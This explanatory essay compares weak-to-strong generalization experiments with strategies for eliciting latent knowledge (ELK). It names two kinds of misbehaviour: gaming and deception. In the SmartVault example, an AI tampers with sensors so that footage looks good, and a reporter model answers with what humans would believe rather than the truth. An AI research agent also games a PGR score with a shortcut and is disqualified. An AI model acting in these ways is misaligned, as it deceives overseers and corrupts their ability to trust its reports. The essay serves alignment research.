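# Weak-to-strong techniques and strategies for eliciting latent knowledge: which match, and whether known counterexamples predict failures

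## The two research problems and the failure they share

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. When researchers train a capable model on labels from a less capable one, the capable model often becomes more accurate than its teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Both lines of research start from the worry that a model trained on unreliable human judgments may learn to give whatever answer the judges would have given, even where it has the information to give a better one. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the models' outputs, which helps only while the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Nobody can reliably judge, for example, whether a million lines of intricate code are safe to run.

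In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem and tested training strategies on paper by trying to describe a situation in which each would fail. ARC identified the core difficulty, in its announcement of the report, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Two years later, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran experiments for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in which they trained large OpenAI language models on labels produced by small ones.

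### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The actuators are too complicated for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterward. People judge whether the outcome in a forecast looks good. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast footage this model scores highest.

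The search judges action sequences by how good their forecast footage looks. Some sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, but others, too complicated for a person to follow, might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to add cameras, which make tampering harder, but they decline to rely on this because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once. They also object to having people keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

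To forecast correctly that a camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must account for whatever makes the camera show it. Its internal computation therefore contains the information that something is wrong, even though the forecast footage does not reveal it. As an alternative, they propose a second output, the reporter, which uses the same computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the overseers can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

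The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases that people understand. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault. Its attempts at tampering would be blatant, so people could say with confidence what had happened, and developers could fine-tune the reporter on those answers (fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset). They would hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer honestly where nobody can supply a label. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into human terms.

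### Two reporters that agree wherever people can judge

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues describe both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each node has a rule that gives its probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together the rules determine the probability of every combination of values. Inference means using the observed values of some nodes to work out how likely the possible values of the rest are.

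The predictor's net is large, and its nodes can stand for anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage and the actions, infers the others, and uses them to predict the later footage. The human's net has different nodes. A person who labels training data sees the early footage, the actions and the later footage, infers the values of the nodes in their own net, and uses the relevant ones to answer each question.

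The goal of ELK is to train a reporter that is a direct translator, which uses a function to convert values of the predictor's nodes into values of the human's nodes, then answers as the human would from those values. Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with the options "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The function finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the human's options covers it.

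The human simulator takes another route to the same nodes. It discards everything in the predictor's net except the early footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage, and runs the human's own inference on those. In symbols, let *z* be the values of all the predictor's nodes, *v*₁ and *v*₂ the early and later footage, and *a* the actions. The two reporters then fill in the human's nodes *h* as follows:

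- Direct translator: *h* = *T*(*z*), where *T* is the translating function.
- Human simulator: *h* = *I*(*v*₁, *a*, *v*₂), where *I* is the human's inference from what she can see.

The first formula gives what the human ought to believe given everything in the predictor's net, while the second gives what she would believe after watching the video.

When the camera shows a robber walking out with the diamond, both reporters answer that it is gone. When the diamond is stolen but the footage looks normal, the direct translator still answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The training data contain only cases of the first kind, because those are the ones people can label. Both reporters therefore get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), and the data give no reason to prefer either. If the labels contain human mistakes, the data favor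 the simulator. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would produce, but they reject the method because it could produce the human simulator. In a vault that relies on a human simulator, the search would again favor tampering that people cannot detect.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general account of what the translating functions should be, or of why such functions should exist for any two ways of modeling the world. They work around this gap by choosing cases in which the right translation is clear, such as the location of a diamond.

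### Builder and breaker

The argument so far is one round of a game that Christiano and colleagues use as their research method. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then describes a test case, which is a possible world with enough detail about how the predictor works and how people label the data to settle whether the strategy succeeds. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can still look for an inconsistency in the scenario by asking for more detail, or argue that training would produce the good reporter. If that defense works, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the scenario stands as a counterexample and the builder needs a new strategy.

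In the SmartVault round, the strategy was to train on easy questions, the test case was the pair of differing Bayes nets, and the bad reporter was the human simulator. Later rounds tried richer training data, then penalties on how the reporter computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each strategy they tried.

A test case only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to reason in messier ways than inference in a Bayes net, but they hold that a sound strategy should still work if a predictor does use Bayes net inference. They defend this strict standard because a method that depends on people keeping up with an AI could stop working soon after the AI overtakes them, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Testing proposals this way is also fast, because two people can refute a proposal on paper well before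 anyone could code it. However, it does not provide an estimate of how often a failure would occur in practice.

The breaker wins only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model has the information that makes it wrong. A case in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but one in which a thief replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. The clearest sign that the model has the information is that its predictor correctly forecasts the effects of an event while the reporter answers that it did not happen. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge. They rely on cases that leave little room for doubt, and they call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK.

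A solution may also use only about as much computation as training the predictor without a reporter, and the resulting model has to run about as fast and predict about as well. If honest reporting took much more computation or made the model slower or less accurate, someone would deploy a system without it. Several of the later counterexamples depend on these limits. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

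### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues wanted a version of the problem that they could study with existing models, so they replaced the human overseer with a small language model and the future superhuman system with a large one. Both models had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The researchers reasoned that pretraining should have given the large model good internal representations of many tasks, so the small model would only need to draw out what the large one could already do.

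The experiment has three steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. They then have it label examples that were not in its training data.
2. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, which stands for everything the larger model can do on the task.

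The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. A student at 61%, between a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, also scores 0.5.

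Computing PGR requires correct labels, which nobody would have for the questions that matter most in ELK. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to measure performance. They also checked results against these labels many times while developing their methods, and as a safeguard they kept about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4, out of that process.

The students and supervisors came from a family of models built like GPT-4, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The researchers tested them on three kinds of task. The first was 22 standard language datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers converted to two-way classification so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model has to name the best move. The third was reward modeling.

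A reward model assigns a single number to a response, given the prompt that led to it. Developers train it on pairs of responses for which a person has said which one is better. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the model's probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Errors in the reward model can therefore become errors in the assistant's behavior. Burns and colleagues left out that last stage and measured only how often the reward model agreed with the human preference, using data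 from the training of ChatGPT. Later work has kept the design: *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same supervisor, student and ceiling to reward models.

### What naive fine-tuning recovered

Naive fine-tuning is Burns and colleagues' term for training the student on the weak labels with no further technique. In their December 2023 results, students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing of model sizes, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

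Language tasks gave the best results. In their summary, Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4, with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), typically recovered about half the gap. Recovery rose with the size of the supervisor and the size of the student. The summary figure looks generous for the widest gaps, though, since elsewhere in the paper they report a median recovery of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

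In chess, by contrast, recovery for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than the supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this loss, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the same model before fine-tuning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes the second comparison and finds that weak-to-strong training made the student worse on some tasks, where the supervisor was less accurate than the student had been before training.

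Students did worst on reward modeling, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Because this task is the closest to how developers steer assistants, Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They recovered more of the gap with an auxiliary confidence loss on the language tasks, bootstrapping in chess, and generative fine-tuning in reward modeling, but no technique worked on every task.

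PGR has since gone much higher, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including naive fine-tuning, and reached 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days devising new methods and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports less even results from follow-up tests. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which is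 within the noise.

These scores are limited evidence about elicitation. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time, so the labels indirectly guided their choice of method. An overseer of the SmartVault would have no such score. A high PGR also does not show where the accuracy came from. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the student pick it, ignoring the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entry. The source of the gain can be unclear in ordinary weak-to-strong training too, because the supervisor has learned from correct labels and may know things that the student does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* therefore treats the student's gain as a mixture of knowledge drawn out of the student and knowledge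 passed on by the supervisor.

### The shared failure

Burns and colleagues connect their work to ELK themselves. In their survey of earlier research, they describe their setup as a "general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". When they analyze how students go wrong, they discuss a student that learns to predict how the weak supervisor would have classified each example, and they cite the human simulator as the same concern in the theoretical literature. In an appendix footnote, they equate imitating the weak model with what Christiano and colleagues call learning the human simulator.

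The rest of the correspondence is inference. The weak supervisor corresponds to the human, the pretrained student to the predictor that holds the knowledge, and the fine-tuned student's answers to the reporter's. A student that gives the correct label where the supervisor would have erred behaves like a direct translator, and one that reproduces the error behaves like a human simulator. The match is loose in one respect, because fine-tuning in the main experiments changes the whole student, whereas the SmartVault's reporter is added to a predictor that keeps doing its original job.

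Naive fine-tuning produces some imitation. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor exactly and score a PGR of zero. Real students stop well short of that, but Burns and colleagues found that they consistently agreed with their supervisors, often noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. That can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

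Changes in accuracy during training also support this. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels, so these figures measure the damage from training longer but don't provide a way to prevent it.

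Contrary to the worry, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy. Burns and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this. Their students had no particular practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes, whereas a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think. The systems that ELK is about may therefore learn to copy their overseers much more easily.

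The experiments also differ from the eventual problem because many of the tasks, or close relatives of them, probably appeared in the pretraining text, which could make the students' knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that labeled 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58, and a larger one reached 64.2% against 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability that the student never saw demonstrated in pretraining, although people can still check whether a model has recognized an everyday object.

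They tested the worry about easy imitation more directly by adding to every prompt a sentence that stated the weak supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. This made imitation trivial, and the average PGR of naive fine-tuning on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The students learned almost nothing except to repeat the verdict. The setup is artificial, because these students only had to read the verdict, whereas a human simulator would have to work out what a person would conclude. Still, it is the closest the 2023 experiments come to the situation Christiano and colleagues describe, and naive fine-tuning failed as it does in their counterexample.

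## What counts as a match, and what a counterexample predicts

Naive fine-tuning clearly resembles the ELK strategy of training a reporter on easy questions. Other resemblances between the two lines of research are harder to judge. For example, two methods may both count as regularization but change different parts of a model for different reasons.

A weak-to-strong technique can match an ELK strategy in three respects:

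- It acts on the same thing, which may be the labels, the loss, the weights or the model's internal representations.
- It gives the same reason to expect a direct translator instead of a human simulator.
- It rests on the same assumptions, such as that the labels are correct.

A match is close if the technique and the strategy have the same target, the same assumptions and the same reason for working. It is partial if the reason is the same but the target or an assumption differs, and nominal if the methods look alike but the reason differs. The reason matters most because a counterexample describes a situation in which that reason fails. If a technique works for some other reason, the counterexample has little bearing on it.

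Burns and colleagues do not pair their remedies with particular ELK strategies, so most of the pairs are inferences from how the methods work.

Christiano and colleagues try two broad kinds of strategy. The first kind improves the training data. A person who operates the vault, and so knows about any tampering, could supply the labels. AI assistants could help people understand more of what happens in the vault, or people could adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the footage. The second kind penalizes the reporter during training if it is complex, computes for a long time, reads values that the predictor computes late, would work equally well with many other predictors, or gives inconsistent answers about different situations.

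The experimental literature makes the same division. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* distinguishes scalable oversight, which strengthens the overseer, from weak-to-strong generalization, which helps the student generalize correctly from imperfect labels, for example by changing the training objective. ELK's data strategies belong with scalable oversight and its penalties with weak-to-strong generalization. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* treats the two approaches as complementary, although either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly.

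### Three properties of the desired generalization

Burns and colleagues reason that if a strong model already understands a task, its correct answers should have features that researchers can detect without correct labels. They suggest three such features. The student should be able to disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, the desired concept should be natural or salient to the model, and the answers should be consistent.

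The ability to disagree has no counterpart among ELK's main strategies. Christiano and colleagues assume that the training labels are correct, so an honest reporter has nothing to disagree with until after training. The closest they come is an appendix on handling errors in the data. Disagreement is also useful only where the student's answer is better than the weak label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore stresses checking whether the strong model can answer correctly before trying to improve on the weak label.

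Naturalness corresponds fairly well to ELK's complexity penalty. Burns and colleagues expect that eliciting a natural concept should require little change to the model. Christiano and colleagues hope that a direct translator will be simple because it only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept, whereas a human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes how training on weak labels could make existing knowledge salient, using a small two-layer network as the student. The analysis assumes that the student already knows from pretraining which directions in its input matter for each task, so it leaves open whether a real model has that knowledge.

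Of the weak-to-strong techniques, consistency checking has the most direct counterpart among the strategies for eliciting latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues suggest checks ranging from basic logic to cross-examination over many prompts. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing the reporter's answers about different situations. If two action sequences and their footage are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one may be describing what people can see.

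None of the three properties corresponds to ELK's penalties on computation time, reading late values, or working with many predictors. The properties differ in how well they separate the two reporters. A human simulator could be salient, since Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behavior saliently, and it could give a consistent account of what people believe. But it could not correct the human's mistakes, so disagreement is the only one of the three that rules out a perfect simulator by definition, though a student that disagrees may just be wrong.

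### Why wrong labels change the problem

Christiano and colleagues train the reporter to minimize the sum of its question-answering loss and a penalty. The two reporters have the same loss on error-free labels, so training favors whichever has the lower penalty, however small the difference.

Weak labels remove the tie between the simulator and the truthful reporter. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, and that each reporter gives 95% probability to the answer it chooses. The simulator always chooses the label, while the truthful reporter always chooses the correct answer. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a reporter's loss on each example is −ln *p* nats, where *p* is the probability it gave to the label and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

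- Human simulator: −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 nats per example.
- Truthful reporter: 0.8 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.64 nats per example.

The truthful translator's loss is about 0.59 nats higher than the simulator's. In general, with an error rate ε and confidence *p*, the difference is ε × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A penalty must raise the simulator's loss by at least that much more than the translator's before training favors the translator.

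Lowering its confidence helps the truthful reporter only a little. At 80% confidence, which matches the share of labels that are right, its loss falls to 0.50 and the difference to 0.45. Soft labels, which record the supervisor's probabilities instead of only its answer, help somewhat more. Burns and colleagues used them on the language tasks. When a supervisor puts 70% on the wrong answer, a student that puts 95% on the right one has a loss about 1.5 nats higher than a student that copies the supervisor's probabilities. With a hard label, the difference is 2.9 nats.

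The extra loss from answering honestly also grows with the amount of data. Over 10,000 examples, 0.59 nats each comes to roughly 8,500 bits. If the penalty measures the length of the reporter's description in bits, and training adds it once to the total loss, the simulator's description would have to be about 8,500 bits longer than the translator's to make up for this. With a million examples, the difference in length would have to be 100 times as large.

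This calculation assumes that the student can predict the supervisor's errors. If the wrong labels are random flips, no student can predict which ones are wrong, and the truthful reporter with 80% confidence has the lowest loss available. Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on science questions, using linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce its answers exactly and improved little on it. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, the student discarded the random errors but kept the predictable ones, recovering roughly that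 supervisor's original accuracy.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for students that learn linearly, for example by fitting a linear layer on top of fixed representations. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits the first in full and filters out the second, so its mean squared error is

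student's error = inherited part + whatever the student would get wrong even with correct labels.

In one example, weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds. The student's error is 3 in the first world, where it cannot represent the largest supervisor errors, and 6 in the second, where it can. Researchers therefore cannot predict from the supervisors' average error alone whether the student will imitate their mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theory in which, similarly, students surpass their supervisors when they cannot fit the supervisors' mistakes. It also cautions that such abstract results often do not show that practical training reaches the better solution.

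Burns and colleagues' experiments on easy-to-hard generalization are closer to ELK's assumption. They trained models on easy examples with correct labels and tested them on harder ones. Models trained on chess puzzles rated at most 1300 did better on the test puzzles overall than the same models without fine-tuning, but about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or more. Large models trained on easy language examples often performed well. Copying wrong labels cannot explain the weak result on hard chess puzzles, because the training labels were correct.

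### How each line of research handles errors

Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside because the human simulator is a danger even with perfect data, and because they see several promising ways to reduce errors, four of which they suggest in their appendix. They also expect that a method that favored the honest reporter on perfect data would tolerate some small error rate. They note that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts more weight on data quality than they do.

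A more forgiving loss would penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. The procedure generates an alternative answer, then gives the reporter's answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. The simulator would then gain no advantage from arbitrary details of human answers. This loss is difficult to apply to probabilities, which are seldom unambiguously wrong. For example, if the diamond stays in the vault, a forecast of 10% that it would stay is not clearly a mistake. Christiano and colleagues think that drawing many samples from the predictor would get around this.

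An AI critic could also point out how a human judgment might be mistaken. People might often be unsure and give no label, which is acceptable as long as there are enough cases where they are confident. But a sufficiently sophisticated critic could make people unsure of anything.

If the reporter needed less data, a higher error rate would be acceptable. With 10,000 examples, any rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. However, a shortcut that speeds up learning, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, might favor the simulator.

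Finally, developers could look for the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter in cases where the honest reporter and the simulator would disagree. They could discard these examples or relabel them more carefully.

These suggestions differ from weak-to-strong training in how frequent the errors are. Christiano and colleagues discuss error rates as low as one in a billion, which in the calculation above would add about three billionths of a nat per example to the truthful reporter's loss. Weak supervisors are often wrong on a fifth of the examples or more, so their errors are too common to count as outliers.

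Weak-to-strong researchers have nevertheless tried similar remedies. The usual loss pushes the student to cover every answer the supervisor considers possible. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with reverse KL divergence, which lets the student concentrate on the answers to which the supervisor gives high probability. The new loss did better in most settings, but it still relies on the supervisor's confidence, so it still penalizes the student heavily for contradicting a confident mistake. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) compares a wider family of losses after adding noise to the labels. As noise rose to 40%, several were more robust than cross-entropy, and one based on Hellinger distance was the most robust. Added noise probably has little pattern for a student to learn, so it is an easier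 test than systematic human error. Burns and colleagues had tried a different noise-robust loss in 2023 and found no improvement.

Results for discarding labels have also changed. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct. In general knowledge, mathematics and chess, students trained on the labels predicted to be correct did nearly as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. If the predictor is trained on questions with known answers, as such classifiers ordinarily are, its predictions on harder questions depend on the same extrapolation that ELK calls into doubt.

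### The pairs

The grades in the table reflect how the methods work, not how well they perform. No technique that trains on weak labels can be a close match for an ELK penalty, because those penalties assume correct labels.

| Weak-to-strong technique | Nearest ELK strategy | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard training with correct labels | Training on easy questions | Close | Fine-tuning replaces the separate reporter |
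| Naive fine-tuning | Training on easy questions | Partial | Weak labels contain errors |
| Weight decay, dropout, limits on weight changes | Complexity penalty | Partial | The penalty must outweigh label errors, not break a tie |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | Forgiving loss | Partial | It trusts the student's confidence, not the human's doubt |
| Label filtering | Discarding or rechecking outliers | Partial | Errors are common, not rare |
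| Bootstrapping | AI assistance for human labelers | Partial | A new model takes over the labeling, while in ELK people learn more |
| Generative fine-tuning | Complexity penalty | Partial | It changes the representations and does not penalize the simulator |
| Consistency between rephrased inputs | Consistency across situations | Nominal | A simulator would also answer a rephrased question the same way |
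| None in the 2023 experiments | Penalties on computation time, late values and working with many predictors | None | No technique to compare |

### From a counterexample to a prediction

A counterexample shows that a strategy could produce a human simulator. One successful experiment doesn't refute that, and a single failure may have another cause. Comparing a counterexample with experimental results requires restating it as a conditional prediction: if condition C holds, technique T should produce the simulator.

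Condition C must include the feature that makes the counterexample work, such as a predictor much larger than the human's model of the world. The student must also be able to imitate the supervisor, and the full training objective must reward imitation more than truthful answers. Without that last requirement, the prediction is too strong. If the honest reporter and the simulator score equally well, the counterexample implies only that training might produce the simulator, so an honest result wouldn't contradict it.

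An experiment confirms the prediction if C holds, the student knows enough to answer correctly, and the student still repeats the supervisor's particular mistakes. The evidence is stronger if the failure goes away when researchers remove C and change nothing else. The experiment with science questions comes close to this standard for naive fine-tuning, because it compared predictable errors with random ones at the same accuracy.

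An experiment would refute the prediction only if C held, training ran long enough for the objective to take effect, and the student still answered correctly where the supervisor erred. If researchers stop training early, the student may be correct only because it has not yet learned to imitate the supervisor.

In other cases the prediction remains untested, often because nobody has checked whether C holds. A low PGR is also inconclusive, since the student may lack the relevant knowledge or fine-tuning may have damaged it. A better measure is how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on questions that the strong ceiling model answers correctly, although the ceiling model may have learned some of those answers from its own training labels.

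Checking C can require correct labels. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same unlabeled data and the same predictions from every supervisor. Training on one of the supervisors raises the mean squared error by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 3 in the second. Experimenters can use some correct labels to tell the worlds apart, but an overseer who has none cannot.

Condition C may also hold only for larger models than anyone has tested. In a deliberately simplified example from Christiano and colleagues, a method that works on a predictor built as a Bayes net of up to a billion parameters might keep working on a messier, more realistic AI until that AI reached a trillion parameters. A refutation on a small model would then be correct for that model but leave the prediction untested for larger ones.

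## Penalties on how the reporter computes, and ordinary regularization

Two reporters that give the same answers to every training question can still compute them differently. Christiano and colleagues try to use that difference through four penalties, on complexity, running time, use of values computed late, and compatibility with many predictors. For each one, they give a reason why a human simulator should be penalized more than a direct translator, then describe a situation in which it is penalized less.

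Regularization methods discourage a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Burns and colleagues tried several of them, hoping to keep students from fitting their supervisors' mistakes.

### Complexity

The complexity penalty relies on the translator being simpler than the simulator. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning to answer even one question. Christiano and colleagues suggest widening the gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a narrow topic, such as which places contain diamonds, because a translator for that topic has to locate only a few concepts. Their pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

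The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator may become more complex without any obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translation is fairly simple, but it gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still for atoms and then fields. At some point, imitating the human takes fewer parameters than translating.

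Christiano and colleagues give a more precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules about their neighbors. Their imaginary predictor simulates every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern's. The human simulator stores only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler program.

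### Regularizers that resemble the complexity penalty

Christiano and colleagues name weight decay and early stopping as complexity penalties. The links to the other methods below are inferences from how those methods work.

- **Weight decay** shrinks a model's weights during training, usually through the same sum of squares that appears in the ELK pseudocode.
- **Dropout** switches off randomly chosen units during training, which discourages solutions that depend on a few units working together exactly.
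- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** freezes the original weights and learns a restricted change to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a change of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% of the full matrix.
- **Training a linear probe first** means fitting a linear classifier to the frozen model's representations and only then fine-tuning every layer, so that the early stages of training don't distort what the model learned in pretraining.

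Burns and colleagues saw no significant gain over naive fine-tuning from stronger weight decay or dropout, from LoRA at any rank they tried, or from training a linear probe first. They describe these experiments as preliminary and say they did not tune the methods optimally.

This would fit the counterexample's prediction only if imitation were simpler than translation in these students, which nobody measured. Burns and colleagues suggest a different cause in a footnote. Their students tended to be bad at imitating weak labels, so regularization might matter more where a student can fit the labels well. A penalty on the human simulator can't achieve much if training was producing little simulation.

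The footnote is probably only part of the explanation, since the students did copy some mistakes, and many lost accuracy late in training. Other causes are possible. Training on the language tasks already used early stopping based on held-out weak labels, which may have left less for other regularizers to improve. A penalty strong enough to outweigh frequent label errors may also prevent useful changes. And ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero, not toward their pretrained values, so in a fine-tuned student it penalizes the model's existing knowledge as well as any imitation it has learned. The ELK penalty applies only to the reporter, which is separate from the predictor.

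An experiment by the research group EleutherAI comes closer to that arrangement. The group trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and found weak-to-strong generalization on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. It also froze Llama and used the weak labels to fit linear classifiers to its internal activations, varying the penalty on the classifiers' squared weights. Each classifier was a small, separate, penalized reporter on an unchanged predictor. A penalty of 0.01 worked about as well as any, and stronger ones gave no clear gain. On many datasets the classifiers did worse than the fine-tuned students, which themselves used rank-8 LoRA and early stopping. Because the weak labels contain errors, the experiment doesn't directly test the ELK penalty.

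A weight penalty provably helps in some settings. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. They prove that a student can reach a lower test error than its teacher by compensating for the teacher's insufficient regularization, or by using a penalty better aligned with the target. The first result concerns a teacher that fitted its own training data too closely, which is a different fault from the consistent errors of a person who cannot see the theft. The second requires a penalty that suits the target, and choosing one without correct labels is much of what makes ELK hard.

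A more informative experiment would regularize students that can easily imitate their supervisors. The prompts that stated the supervisor's verdict would be a poor choice, because copying a verdict is simpler than answering the question, so a complexity penalty would probably encourage copying. Burns and colleagues' science-question classifiers would make a fairer test, because both the imitation and the better answer were linear functions of the same representations.

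### Early stopping

Early stopping limits how long training lasts, and a student that trains for fewer steps usually ends up closer to its pretrained state. It therefore belongs with the complexity penalty rather than the penalty on running time, which applies to how long the finished reporter takes to answer.

Early stopping is the only regularizer in the 2023 experiments with a sizable measured benefit, and most of that benefit depended on correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping by the correct labels raised PGR by 15 points. Burns and colleagues also tried a version that an overseer could use, which stops when agreement with held-out weak labels is highest. It gained about 10 points less, or only about a third as much. The 15-point figure may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value.

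Agreement with held-out weak labels is a poor guide to true accuracy because it also improves when the student learns its supervisor's predictable mistakes. Agreement can therefore keep rising after true accuracy has started to fall. The auxiliary confidence loss reduces this overfitting on the language tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) instead drops the labels the supervisor is unsure about, so that the student has fewer errors to fit.

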